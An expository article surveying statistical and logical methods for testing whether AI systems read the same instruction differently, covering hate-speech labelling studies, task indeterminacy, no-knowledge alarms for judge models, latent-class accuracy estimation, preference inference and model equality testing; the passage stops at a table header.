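# Testing whether two general-purpose AI systems interpret the same task differently

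## What it means for two systems to interpret a task differently

Two AI systems interpret a task differently when they receive the same instruction and act on different readings of it. For example, suppose two systems are asked to flag "derogatory" reader comments, and only one flags a comment that refers to a group of people by a slur but calls them great people. The system that flagged it may treat every slur as derogatory, while the other may go by the tone of the whole sentence, and the word "derogatory" allows both readings.

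Real systems disagree on sentences like this one. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) ran more than 1.3 million generated sentences about 125 groups through seven systems that detect hate speech. On positive sentences containing racial slurs, especially slurs against Black people, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave hate scores between 0.855 and 0.998 on a scale from 0 to 1, while OpenAI's dedicated moderation tool gave scores between 0.018 and 0.142. That tool takes no written instruction, so the gap is not clear evidence that two systems read the same instruction differently. But the general-purpose models in the study all received the same prompt, which did not define hate speech, and their scores also differed. Over thousands of hostile sentences about "woke people", Mistral Large averaged 0.739 and GPT-4o averaged 0.464.

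*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) uses "general-purpose AI" to mean AI built on large language models that a prompt alone can direct to an almost unlimited range of tasks. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to estimate what comes next. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The prompt, or instruction, is the text that the model continues. A system is a model together with the application around it, such as ChatGPT and the OpenAI model it uses.

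Older AI tools did one job, and their developers had to decide in advance what counted as a correct output. Relins and Birks argue that general-purpose AI has no such settled standard for its open-ended outputs. Anyone comparing two of these systems will therefore often have no agreed correct answers to check them against.

Researchers cannot observe an interpretation directly, so they infer it from the instruction, the input and the output. One output is rarely enough, because several readings fit it. A system's own explanation is limited evidence because it is also output. Relins and Birks point to experiments in which models' written reasoning often failed to reflect the factors that had determined the answer.

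"Subjective bias" is not an established technical term, though it would be a natural name for a system's tendency to favour one reading of a task. The relevant research goes by several other names, including measurement invariance, task framing and interpretive ambiguity, which differ slightly in meaning.

### Four causes of different answers

Different labels on one comment are weak evidence of different readings, because noise, unequal ability and different priorities can produce them as well.

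Noise is variation, with no consistent direction, in one system's answers to the same item. A model normally picks each token at random, weighted by the probabilities it has computed, so a system may flag a comment on one run and approve it on the next. Answers still vary at a "temperature" setting of zero, where the model always takes the most probable token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces this remaining variation to the way servers process many users' requests in batches. Batch size changes with the load and affects the order in which the hardware adds up rounded numbers, which can change the result. For example, a computer returns 0 if it adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, but 0.1 if it subtracts 10²⁰ from itself before adding 0.1.

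The remedy is the repeated sample: put the same item to the same system many times and record how often each answer comes back. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the spread of answers to a fixed question (prediction noise) from the accident of which questions a test happens to contain (data noise). If $A$ is a model's score on question $x$ with random draw $\epsilon$, then

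$$\mathrm{Var}_{x,\epsilon}[A] = \mathrm{Var}_x[\mathrm{E}_\epsilon[A]] + \mathrm{E}_x[\mathrm{Var}_\epsilon[A]]$$

The last term is the prediction noise, and averaging over repeated samples reduces it. Re-running the same questions does not reduce the data noise, which is one reason comparing two systems requires statistical tests. When Wang compared models in pairs, the prediction noise was usually larger than the data noise, so with a single run per item, prediction noise can easily hide a real difference or be mistaken for one.

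A difference in ability is harder to rule out. A weak system may understand "derogatory" exactly as its user intended and still miss a misspelt slur. Its answers may also vary from run to run, which looks like ambiguity in the task, but *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025) warns that a problem with only one reading can simply be too hard for the model. *Ambig-DS* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do data-science work, checks for ability and interpretation separately. Its tasks leave open which quantity the agent should predict or which measure should be used to judge the prediction. The evaluators first check whether the agent produced a submission that the scoring program accepts. If it did, they check whether the agent pursued the intended goal or the alternative. An agent that crashes has failed at execution, while one that submits a working prediction of the wrong quantity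 has silently interpreted the task differently.

Hate speech is again a good example of a true difference in interpretation. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) gave four language models the same prompt and the sentences of HateCheck, a published test suite. All four agreed closely with the published labels, with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on hateful and on harmless sentences) above 0.95, but they drew the line in different places. Among 325 hateful sentence templates filled in with women as the target, Hy4 Preview missed 30 and MiniMax M3.1 Flash missed two. Hy4's explanations for its misses mostly described the sentence as personal dislike or as aimed at an individual. Hy4 is unlikely to have missed them through lack of ability, because it flagged the same wording when the target was another group. MiniMax wrongly marked as hateful 27 of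 173 sentences that quote hate speech to challenge it, and some of its explanations acknowledged the quotation.

Two systems can also agree on what an instruction means but rank its demands differently. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values and gave them to twelve models. In one, a user who presents to the board in half an hour wants a paragraph promising that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs, with no caveats. The request is clear, but a system may prioritise either the user's wishes or the accuracy of what the board hears. The models diverged substantially on over 70,000 of the requests, and some preferences varied by developer. Claude models consistently favoured ethical responsibility, while OpenAI's models and Grok favoured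 efficiency.

It can be hard to tell whether two systems read an instruction differently or have different priorities. A system that flags the slur in a friendly sentence may define "derogatory" more broadly than the other system, or it may share the definition and give the slur more weight than the praise. One way to test this is to add a definition to the instruction. If the difference then disappears, the systems had probably been reading the word differently. When Wang and Song added HateCheck's own definition, which lists sex among the protected characteristics, Hy4's excess rate of misses for women fell only from 8.3 to 6.7 percentage points, a change that chance could explain. A difference that remains is ambiguous evidence, because the system may have different priorities or may quote the definition but fail to apply it.

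### Bias and its reference

A difference is systematic if it keeps the same direction over many items and repeated runs. Calling it a bias also requires naming the standard it departs from. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, define bias as deviation from a standard and stress that the same thing can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. For example, a self-driving car trained only on Pittsburgh streets may match Pittsburgh driving perfectly but deviate from driving in the United States as a whole.

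For an AI system's answers the reference can be any of these:

- an answer key, such as HateCheck's labels
- human judges
- a written rule, such as the specification that OpenAI publishes for its models' behaviour
- another system
- the same system on an altered input, for instance the same sentence about a different group

Whether systems appear to misinterpret a task can depend on what their answers are compared with. All four of Wang and Song's models mislabeled the same 26 HateCheck sentences, where independent errors would have produced about three such cases. Nearly all of the 26 abuse an individual or a target outside the protected groups, as in "You are human garbage." The models flagged these sentences as hateful, but HateCheck reserves that label for attacks on protected groups. Measured against the answer key, the four models share a bias. Comparing them with one another shows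 no difference on these sentences, and by a broader definition of hate speech they were right. *Digital Guardians* (2025) reports a similar problem with reader comments from German online newspapers. The commercial tools it tested had learned from definitions of hate speech that did not match the one behind the test data, so a low score on such a test partly reflects the difference between definitions.

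A bias in this sense is not necessarily unfair. Danks and London complain that people use the word sometimes to describe and sometimes to criticize, and that this harms debates. In machine learning, some bias in the descriptive sense can be necessary. Many rules fit the same examples, so a program that learns from examples needs some assumptions, called its "inductive bias", to handle new cases. For the normative sense, *Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2025) draws on a 1996 paper by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, who used "bias of moral import" to mean unfair discrimination, which is denying people a good or giving them a bad outcome on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds.

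Stinson's example is alphabetical order. In 2020 Toronto-area school boards assigned children to online classes by surname and then hired teachers too slowly. Pupils whose names began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for lessons. Stinson also once supervised a university exam where alphabetical seating had put about 80 students with Z names in one hall, all but one of them Asian. The statistical skew was similar, but nobody was disadvantaged, because that hall had the same light, paper and desks as the others. In the same way, counting can show that one system flags more comments about a group than another does, but whether that is unfair depends on who is disadvantaged and on what grounds.

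### Items with more than one right answer

An answer key assumes that every item has one correct answer. In *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2024) examine tasks for which this is false, a condition they call task indeterminacy. They give it two sources, ambiguity and vagueness. An instruction is ambiguous when it provides too little information to single out one interpretation, and vague when it does not make clear where to draw the line. To illustrate ambiguity, they use the task of classifying the remark "William is such a Cheesehead!" as derogatory or not. An American may know "Cheesehead" as an affectionate name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers football team and answer no, while a Dutch rater may know it as a slur from the Second World War and answer yes. Vagueness would remain even if everyone knew the same facts. For example,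 two people may agree that "not the sharpest" is a mild insult but disagree about whether a mild insult is derogatory.

The usual practice is to ask several people and merge their ratings into one "gold label". Performance is then the probability that the system's response $\hat{Y}_L$ equals the merged human rating $\hat{Y}_R$:

$$M = P(\hat{Y}_L = \hat{Y}_R)$$

Guerdan and colleagues replace the single label with a valid response set $\mathcal{Y}_v$, which contains every response that is correct under at least one reasonable interpretation. For the Cheesehead item it is {Yes, No}. What they call true performance is the probability that the response falls anywhere in the set:

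$$M^* = P(\hat{Y}_L \in \mathcal{Y}_v)$$

Suppose systems A and B each label 100 comments, of which 80 are clear and 20 have two valid answers. Each system gets 72 of the clear ones right. On the other 20, A happens to share the majority's reading and matches the gold label on all of them, while B matches it on ten. A therefore scores 92 and B scores 82. If every valid answer counted as right, both would score 92. The ten-point gap comes from a difference in interpretation, but a ranking based on the gold labels would make A look like the better system.

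Finding the valid set for every item takes a lot of work, so Guerdan and colleagues propose bounds on a system's true score that require less information. If a researcher knows only that a fifth of the comments are open, B's true score could be anywhere from 82 to 100, since all 18 of its mismatches might be on open comments. A researcher who knows which 20 are open can see that eight of the mismatches were errors on clear comments, so B's true score can be at most 92. To find the open items, Guerdan and colleagues suggest sorting items by how much raters or model responses agree, but careless raters also disagree.

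Guerdan and colleagues support their claim that gold labels understate performance with an experiment on randomly generated data. The result nearly follows from the definitions, because when the gold label is itself a valid answer, accepting further answers can only raise the score. How many items in real tests are indeterminate remains an open question. The framework also covers only tasks with a fixed list of responses, and it requires someone to decide which interpretations are "reasonable". Guerdan and colleagues argue that deleting ambiguous items is generally not a workable alternative, because many people regard judgements of harm and safety as inherently subjective. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same difficulty for judge models, which are language models that grade the outputs of others.

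### Three questions to keep apart

A score that accepts every valid answer can hide a difference between two systems. If one system always answers yes on comments where both yes and no are valid, and the other always answers no, both get full marks even though they differ as consistently as two systems can. Evaluators therefore have to ask separately whether the systems differ, whether the difference has a consistent direction, and whether either system is wrong.

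Repeated sampling can show whether two systems' answers differ from each other more than each system's answers vary between samples. The direction of the difference, such as which system is stricter, shows only over many items, and it may hold on average without holding in every context. Zhang and colleagues had three models judge 5,000 responses against OpenAI's published specification. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as problematic, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and OpenAI's o3 35.5%. Claude was the strictest overall, but it disagreed with o3 on about a third of the responses, far more than the 12.6-point gap between their totals. Zhang and colleagues found no evaluator that was strict or lenient in every context.

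These counts cannot show whether any of the three evaluators was wrong. Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and attributed most of them to different interpretations of the specification, and fewer to oversight or error. Judging one evaluator wrong would require a reference outside all three, and the obvious candidate, the specification, is the text they disagree about.

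## What disagreement alone can prove when there is no answer key

If two systems give different answers to a yes/no question that has one correct answer, one of them is wrong. The number of disagreements therefore limits how accurate the two can be, even when nobody knows the correct answers. Suppose two systems label the same 100 comments as derogatory or harmless and disagree on 30. Exactly one of them is right on each of those 30. Even if both are right on the other 70, they have only 170 correct labels between them, so at least one has 85 or fewer.

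If the systems had agreed on all 100 comments, both could still have any score from zero to perfect. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) builds a "logic of unsupervised evaluation" (evaluation without ground truth) on this difference between agreement and disagreement. The logic applies to any task with a fixed list of labels. It cannot be used to grade an essay, but it can be used to test judge models that compare two essays and answer "first", "second" or "tie".

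With three labels, two judges who disagree may both be wrong, but the limit still holds. The human experts behind MT-Bench, a benchmark made of such comparisons, agreed with one another about 80% of the time. If two experts disagree on 20% of the items, at least one is right on no more than 90%. Corrada-Emmanuel argues that anyone who publishes an answer key made by disagreeing experts should report what the disagreement implies about the experts' accuracy, because readers can't tell from "80% agreement" alone whether to worry.

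### An alarm that needs no answers

The same reasoning works even if we know only how often each judge used each label. Take a judge who calls four of ten comments derogatory and six harmless. Suppose that seven of the ten are in fact derogatory and that only one of the six "harmless" labels is right. The other five "harmless" labels then went to derogatory comments, so the judge caught exactly two of the seven, and a count of three would contradict the label totals. A ten-item test has 286 possible combinations of the number of derogatory comments in the key and the number of correct answers for each label. Only 35 of them fit a judge who used "derogatory" four times and "harmless" six times.

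In symbols, let $Q_a$ be the number of items whose true label is $a$, $R_b$ the number of times the judge answered $b$, and $R_{a,a}$ and $R_{b,b}$ the judge's correct answers under each label. Then

$$Q_a - R_{a,a} = R_b - R_{b,b}$$

because both sides count the $a$ items that the judge labelled $b$. Equations like this one, together with the requirement that no count is negative or larger than its total, make up a linear program: a search for numbers (here whole numbers) that satisfy a set of linear equations and inequalities.

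The "no-knowledge alarm" uses this program to check whether the judges could all meet a standard set by the user, such as being right on more than half of the derogatory comments and more than half of the harmless ones. The program tries every possible number of derogatory comments in the answer key, from none to all of them. The alarm sounds if no number would allow all the judges to meet the standard.

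Suppose one judge flags 80 of 100 comments and another flags 20. The judge with 20 flags can catch more than half of the derogatory comments only if fewer than 40 comments are derogatory. The judge with 80 flags can leave more than half of the harmless comments unflagged only if more than 60 are derogatory. No answer key meets both conditions, so at least one judge must fall short. For two judges and a 50% standard, the alarm sounds when their flag counts differ by at least half the number of comments, which is a very large gap.

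Real judges sometimes differ that much. Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024), in *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*, had three language models grade 281 answers that Google's PaLM 2 had given to arithmetic problems. Claude Haiku judged 146 of the answers wrong, Mistral Large judged 27 wrong, and GPT-4 Turbo judged 234 wrong. Only the pair of Mistral Large and GPT-4 Turbo set off the alarm. These problems did have an answer key, and it showed that 237 of the answers were wrong. Mistral Large caught 26 of those. GPT-4 Turbo caught 211 but also rejected 23 of the 44 correct answers, so both judges failed the standard.

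Without the key, nobody could have known that both had failed, or which one had if only one did. In the example of 80 and 20 flags, the judge with 20 fails if most comments are derogatory, and the judge with 80 fails if most are harmless. Agreement proves even less, since judges that fail in the same way never disagree. Matching totals can also hide disagreement. If two judges each flagged 50 of 100 comments but never the same one, an item-by-item comparison would show that they disagree on every comment and that at least one of them is right at most half the time.

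Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, describes the alarm as having no false positives. That is true of the logic, but the calculation can be wrong, and it seems wrong in the main example of both 2025 papers, which uses 25 comparisons from MT-Bench. The benchmark's authors chose the first answer five times, the second ten times and a tie ten times, while GPT-4 chose them four, 18 and three times. Corrada-Emmanuel reports that the alarm sounds for any standard above 46% on every label. But suppose the correct labels were six firsts, 14 seconds and five ties. With the counts above, the authors could have been right on five, ten and five of these, and GPT-4 on four, 14 and three. Both would then score at least 60% on every label, so an alarm set at 50% should not sound.

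All of this assumes that each item has one correct label. If "derogatory" has two defensible readings, both systems may be right about a comment on which they disagree. Suppose that 20 of the 30 disagreements in the opening example are of this kind. Then only the other ten must involve an error, so the two systems could have 190 correct labels between them, and the weaker one could be right on as many as 95. If all 30 are of this kind, the disagreement proves nothing about errors. Corrada-Emmanuel accepts this. Strictly, the alarm proves that no answer key exists on which all the judges meet the standard, and one possible reason is that the test has no correct key. So when two systems set off the alarm, no single set of labels fits both well, but neither has necessarily made a mistake.

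Corrada-Emmanuel suggests treating a published answer key as one more judge. If two systems pass together but the alarm sounds when the key is added, either the systems or the key may be wrong.

### Estimating accuracy from three judges

Logic alone can only set limits on how accurate each judge is, and estimating the accuracy itself requires an assumption about how judges make mistakes. The usual method is latent-class estimation, which treats the true label of each item as a hidden ("latent") variable that explains why judges tend to agree. It goes back to a 1979 paper by Dawid and Skene, who, according to Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues, used it to estimate the accuracy of doctors reviewing medical charts. The calculation starts with a guess at the true diagnoses, such as the majority view, and works out how often each doctor would have erred if the guess were right. It then revises the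 guess, giving more weight to the doctors who seem more reliable, and repeats until the estimates stabilize.

Three judges are enough to see how this works. Suppose that half the items are truly "yes", that each judge is as likely to err on a "yes" item as on a "no" item, and that the judges' errors are independent given the truth: knowing that one judge got an item wrong tells you nothing about whether another did. Let $p_1$ be the accuracy of judge 1, and so on. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

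$$a_{12} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

With $c_{12} = 2a_{12} - 1$, this simplifies to $c_{12} = (2p_1-1)(2p_2-1)$. The other two pairs give similar equations, and combining all three leaves one unknown:

$$(2p_1 - 1)^2 = \frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}}$$

Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of items, judges 1 and 3 on 70%, and judges 2 and 3 on 65%. The values of $c$ are 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30, so $(2p_1-1)^2 = 0.64$ and judge 1 is right 90% of the time. The same steps give 80% for judge 2 and 75% for judge 3, so we can calculate all three accuracies from the agreement rates without an answer key.

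Now suppose that these accuracies are the true ones, but judges 2 and 3 tend to make the same mistakes, perhaps because they learned from similar data. They are both wrong on 12.5% of the items, where independent judges would both be wrong on 5%, and this raises their agreement to 80%. Nothing else changes, but the formula now gives very different estimates:

| | True accuracy | Estimate if errors are independent | Estimate if judges 2 and 3 share errors |
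|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 90% | 90% | 78% |
| Judge 2 | 80% | 80% | 92% |
| Judge 3 | 75% | 75% | 85% |

The best judge now looks like the worst, because the formula treats all agreement as a sign of accuracy.

Sometimes the calculation gives an impossible result. If judges 2 and 3 agreed on only 55% of items, judge 1's accuracy would come out at 119%. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues consider it a strength of this kind of calculation that its results can reveal that its assumptions are false. They also describe a subtler check. Any score on a finite test is a fraction, so a result that is not an exact fraction proves that the errors were not independent on that test. The estimates of 78%, 92% and 85% fail this check. The 78% is rounded from a solution to $(2p_1-1)^2 = 0.32$, and the square root of 0.32 is not an exact fraction. However, almost any three judges would fail, because chance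 alone nearly always leaves some correlation between errors on a finite test.

The assumption that judges err equally in both directions is also doubtful when testing how they read an instruction. A judge with a narrow reading of "derogatory" will mostly err by missing derogatory comments. Suppose three such judges each miss 40% of the derogatory comments, independently, and never flag a harmless one. On a test with equal numbers of both, each judge is right 80% of the time, but any two agree on 76% of the comments, so the formula estimates their accuracy at 86%. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues solve the problem without this assumption. Three judges can answer a yes-or-no item in eight ways, whose frequencies add up to one, so the data give seven independent numbers. These match the seven unknowns: the share of "yes" items, and each judge's accuracy on "yes" items and on "no" items.

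Even this exact calculation has two solutions. Reversing every true label means a judge who was right 90% of the time is now right 10% of the time, but the pattern of agreement stays the same. The second solution comes from taking the negative square root in the formula, which gives accuracies of 10%, 20% and 25%. Researchers choose between the two by assuming that most judges do better than chance or by checking some items themselves.

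Two defensible readings cause the same problem as shared errors. Suppose three systems label 100 comments, of which 80 have a clear answer and 20 could defensibly be labeled yes or no. All three systems label the clear comments correctly. On the other 20, system 1 always answers no, and systems 2 and 3 always answer yes. System 1 therefore agrees with each of the others on 80% of the comments, while systems 2 and 3 agree with each other on 100%. The formula gives system 1 an accuracy of 80% and systems 2 and 3 an accuracy of 100%, although all their answers are defensible. The hidden variable that best explains the agreement is the reading that most of the systems share.

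A fourth system helps only if it takes the minority's side. If errors are independent, the agreement rates of four judges must satisfy

$$c_{12}\,c_{34} = c_{13}\,c_{24} = c_{14}\,c_{23}$$

If system 4 reads the open comments as system 1 does, the last product is 1 and the other two are 0.36, which shows that one hidden truth does not explain the data. If system 4 reads them as systems 2 and 3 do, all three products equal 0.6, so the model fits perfectly even though system 1 still appears to be wrong 20% of the time. And if all the systems share a reading, as Wang and Song's four models seem to have done on 26 HateCheck sentences, a researcher can't tell from their answers that another reading is possible.

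### Ranking systems without correct scores

Often the aim is only to find out which of several systems is best. In *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) asked when judge models' scores are enough to rank systems correctly if nobody knows the correct scores. Their answer depends on how many levels the scoring scale has.

With two levels, pass and fail, two assumptions are enough. The judge must treat all systems alike, so that a right answer has the same chance $t$ of passing whoever wrote it, and a wrong answer the same chance $f$. And $t$ must be larger than $f$. If a share $\pi$ of a system's answers is truly right, the judge passes a share

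$$f + (t-f)\,\pi$$

which rises with $\pi$. The system with more passes is therefore the better one, however poor the judge. Suppose system A gets 70% passes and system B 60%. If the judge passes 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, the true figures are 75% and 62.5%. If it passes 80% and 50%, they are about 67% and 33%. The gap between the systems changes a great deal, but the order does not.

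With three score levels, a judge's errors can even change which system ranks first. Suppose a judge gives 0 points for wrong answers, 1 for partly right answers and 2 for right answers. Of 100 answers from system X, it gives 50 no points, 40 one point and 10 two points. For system Y the numbers are 60, 15 and 25. If the judge is accurate, Y leads by 65 points to 60. But if the judge gives no points to half of the answers that deserve one, and is otherwise accurate, X has 80 partly right answers and Y has 30, so X should lead by 100 points to 80. The scores fit both possibilities equally well, and Vossler and colleagues prove that even unlimited data cannot always show which is correct.

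Vossler and colleagues therefore recommend stating assumptions about the judges as probabilities and checking how much the ranking changes when those assumptions change. They tried this on 19 models, with the fairly weak Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini as judges. On GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, their ranking had a correlation of 0.82 with the true one, against 0.72 for simply averaging the judges' scores. On MMLU Pro, another multiple-choice test, averaging did slightly better (0.83 against 0.82). Their method improved the error margins more clearly. On Omni-MATH, olympiad problems that the judges scored on three levels, intervals that should have contained a model's true rank 95% of the time did so only 56% of the time. This rose to 72% when they allowed for judges that treat some models differently from others, and to 90% with a larger allowance.

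Differing interpretations break the assumption that the judge treats all systems alike. Suppose systems A and B are each right on 72 of 80 clear comments and always give opposite answers on 20 open ones. An otherwise perfect judge who reads the task as A does will pass 92 of A's answers and 72 of B's, while one who reads it as B does will reverse the result. So even with two scoring levels, the ranking may show only which system shares the judge's reading. Vossler and colleagues assume an agreed scoring scale, so their guarantee does not cover this case.

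### Whether behaviour can separate a bias from a preference

Suppose a system labels a friendly sentence that contains a slur as harmless. It may judge by the tone of the sentence, or it may count every slur as derogatory and have missed this one. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that behaviour alone, however much of it one observes, cannot decide between explanations of this kind. The paper is about inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers what a person wants from what the person does. Such programs usually assume that people choose well apart from random slips, but real people also make systematic mistakes.

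Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent by its reward function $R$ and its planner $p$. The reward function gives a number for how much the agent values each action in each situation. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all of the agent's skill and bias. The observer sees only the behaviour, $\pi = p(R)$. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects them, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce $\pi$. So a person who eats cake every day may hate cake and have a bias that makes them eat it.

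That explanation sounds contrived, and one might hope to exclude it by preferring the simplest explanation, as Occam's razor recommends. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Three silly explanations turn out to be almost as short as any explanation can be, because each needs only a description of the behaviour and a few extra lines:

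- The agent wants nothing and just happens to behave this way.
- The agent wants to do exactly what it does, and succeeds perfectly.
- The agent wants to do anything else, and always fails.

Choosing the simpler explanation also doesn't reliably separate an explanation from its reverse. Someone who tries to win at chess and plays well makes the same moves as someone who tries to lose and is terrible at it. The second explanation is almost as simple as the first because it adds only two minus signs, one to the goal and one to the player's skill at pursuing it. The reversed labels in the three-judge example pose the same problem.

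The same move in poker can have two opposite but plausible explanations. Alice holds a full house, Bob bets as if he has something better, and Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with Bob, want him to win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. Armstrong and Mindermann note that someone who could inspect the steps of Alice's reasoning might be able to tell which explanation is right, but only if they knew what those steps meant.

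The weakest part of the argument is the claim that Occam's razor would actually favour a silly explanation over the sensible one. This requires the sensible explanation to be clearly longer, which Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture. They argue that it has to record which of a person's habits are biases and how strong each one is. But a long explanation can still be the shortest way to generate complicated behaviour, just as the laws of physics may be the shortest way to generate what physicists observe. The mirror image does not depend on this conjecture, so we still cannot determine what an agent wants from simplicity alone.

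The way out is to assume something about the agent that its behaviour does not show. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and think that people make them whenever they judge one another's motives. *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, a 2007 paper by the economists Kőszegi and Rabin, shows how much we can infer with a modest assumption. Suppose that before any coin flips, a person prefers a bet that pays \$120 on heads and \$90 on tails to one that pays \$85 on heads and \$120 on tails. After seeing three heads in a row, they prefer the second bet. If we assume that a dollar is worth the same to them after heads as after tails, they must believe that tails is "due", which is the gambler's fallacy. Suppose that, again after three heads, they choose a bet that pays four apples on heads and four oranges on tails over one that pays five oranges on heads and five apples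 on tails. Since we know they expect tails, we can infer that they prefer oranges. Someone who assumed they were rational would find the choice strange, because it gives them one fewer piece of fruit whichever way the coin lands.

The method is to measure the mistake where the preference is obvious and allow for it where the preference is not. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to automate this. They assumed that an agent plans the same way on similar tasks, and that either its goals on some of the tasks are known or it is close to optimal. A neural network then learned how simulated agents planned and used that to infer their goals. This worked better than assuming the wrong bias, but the network planned so imprecisely that the loss was much larger than the gain. Assuming the wrong bias can also lead to the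 wrong goal. In one of their examples, a student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. A program that attributes this to impatience, when the student simply underestimated the work, might conclude that the student enjoys writing all night. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out which wrong assumptions such methods can tolerate, and predicts that some ambiguity will always remain, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

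An AI system's labels raise the same problem. Its reading of the instruction corresponds to the reward function, and its skill corresponds to the planner. Any reading can fit any set of labels if we assume the system made the right mistakes. Researchers who infer a reading have therefore assumed something about skill, usually without saying so. For example, Hy4 Preview's misses on hateful sentences about women are evidence of how it reads the instruction only if a system's skill at spotting hostile wording does not depend on the target. That assumption is reasonable, but it could be false, for instance if the system had seen far fewer examples of hostility towards women.

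With such assumptions, a researcher can work out that one system relies on tone and another on vocabulary. Calling either system biased requires a further assumption about which reading the instruction's author wanted. If both readings are defensible, the systems' behaviour cannot show which one the author wanted.

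## Statistics for comparing two systems' judgments

Statistics can show whether two systems differ, in which direction, and whether the difference is the same for every kind of item, even when nobody knows which interpretation is right. The weakest such claim is that the two systems' outputs differ from each other by more than each system's outputs vary from run to run.

### Whether the outputs differ at all

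*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test of whether two sets of outputs, generated from the same prompts, could have come from one source. The test is for people who use a model over the internet and cannot see what is running. For example, several companies host copies of Meta's open Llama models, and a host may alter its copy to save money without telling customers. A customer can test the host's outputs against the original model's. The test works the same way for models from different developers.

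The test needs a measure of how similar two outputs are, which statisticians call a kernel and write as $k$. Gao and colleagues mostly counted the positions at which two texts have the same token or character. If $a$ and $a'$ are two of system A's outputs for a prompt, and $b$ and $b'$ are two of system B's, the maximum mean discrepancy for that prompt is

$$\mathrm{MMD} = \mathrm{E}[k(a,a')] + \mathrm{E}[k(b,b')] - 2\,\mathrm{E}[k(a,b)]$$

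The discrepancy is large when each system's outputs resemble one another more than they resemble the other system's. For yes/no labels, the similarity function $k$ can be 1 if two labels match and 0 if they don't. Suppose A flags a comment on 90% of runs and B flags it on 60%. Two of A's labels then match 82% of the time, two of B's match 52% of the time, and a label from A matches one from B 58% of the time, so the discrepancy is 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18.

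Chance alone can produce some discrepancy in a small sample, so the next step is a permutation test. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* The test pools the outputs, shuffles them between the two groups, recomputes the discrepancy, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a discrepancy at least as large as the real one. Suppose each system labels one comment five times, and A flags it every time and B never does. There are 252 ways to split the ten labels into two groups of five, and only two of them put all the flags in one group, so the p-value is 0.8%. If A flags the comment four times and B once, 52 of the 252 splits are at least as uneven, so the p-value is 21% and the difference could easily be noise.

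Gao and colleagues tried the test on copies of models they had compressed to lower numerical precision or watermarked (biased in their word choice to make the text traceable). With 25 prompts and about ten outputs for each, the test typically caught a real change about three times in four (median power 77.4%). They then tested 31 commercial services that ran Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 of them differed from Meta's originals.

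Those 11 services show why a positive result is weak evidence that two systems interpret a task differently. Each was supposed to be running the same model as the original, yet Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) gives other examples of serving software changing a model's output. A bug at Anthropic kept the most likely tokens from being chosen for weeks, and Claude sometimes answered English prompts with Thai or Chinese characters. Anyone who compared Claude with another system in those weeks could have found a significant difference unrelated to how either system interpreted the task.

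Ordinary run-to-run variation is less of a problem because the shuffling allows for it. That variation can be large. Karvonen and colleagues report that Thinking Machines Lab got 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs of one model at temperature zero. Differences in wording are a bigger problem. "Derogatory" and "Yes, this comment is derogatory" are very different strings with the same meaning, so a researcher studying interpretation should compare the labels rather than the text.

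A negative result is also weak evidence. When Cai and colleagues applied the test to compressed versions of smaller models, its power stayed below 20% and was often near 5%, the test's false-positive rate. Even a clear positive result doesn't show the direction of the difference. For yes/no labels, the discrepancy equals $2(p-q)^2$, where $p$ and $q$ are the two systems' rates of flagging the comment, so it is the same whichever rate is higher.

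### Whether the disagreement has a direction

Suppose systems A and B label the same 1,000 comments and disagree on 120 of them. They agree on 88%, but some of that agreement is luck, because two systems that each flag a minority of comments at random will still agree on most of the rest. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement we would expect if each system flagged as often as it does but their labels were unrelated. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here are two ways the 120 disagreements could fall:

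| | Both flag | Only A flags | Only B flags | Neither flags | Agreement | Kappa | McNemar's statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
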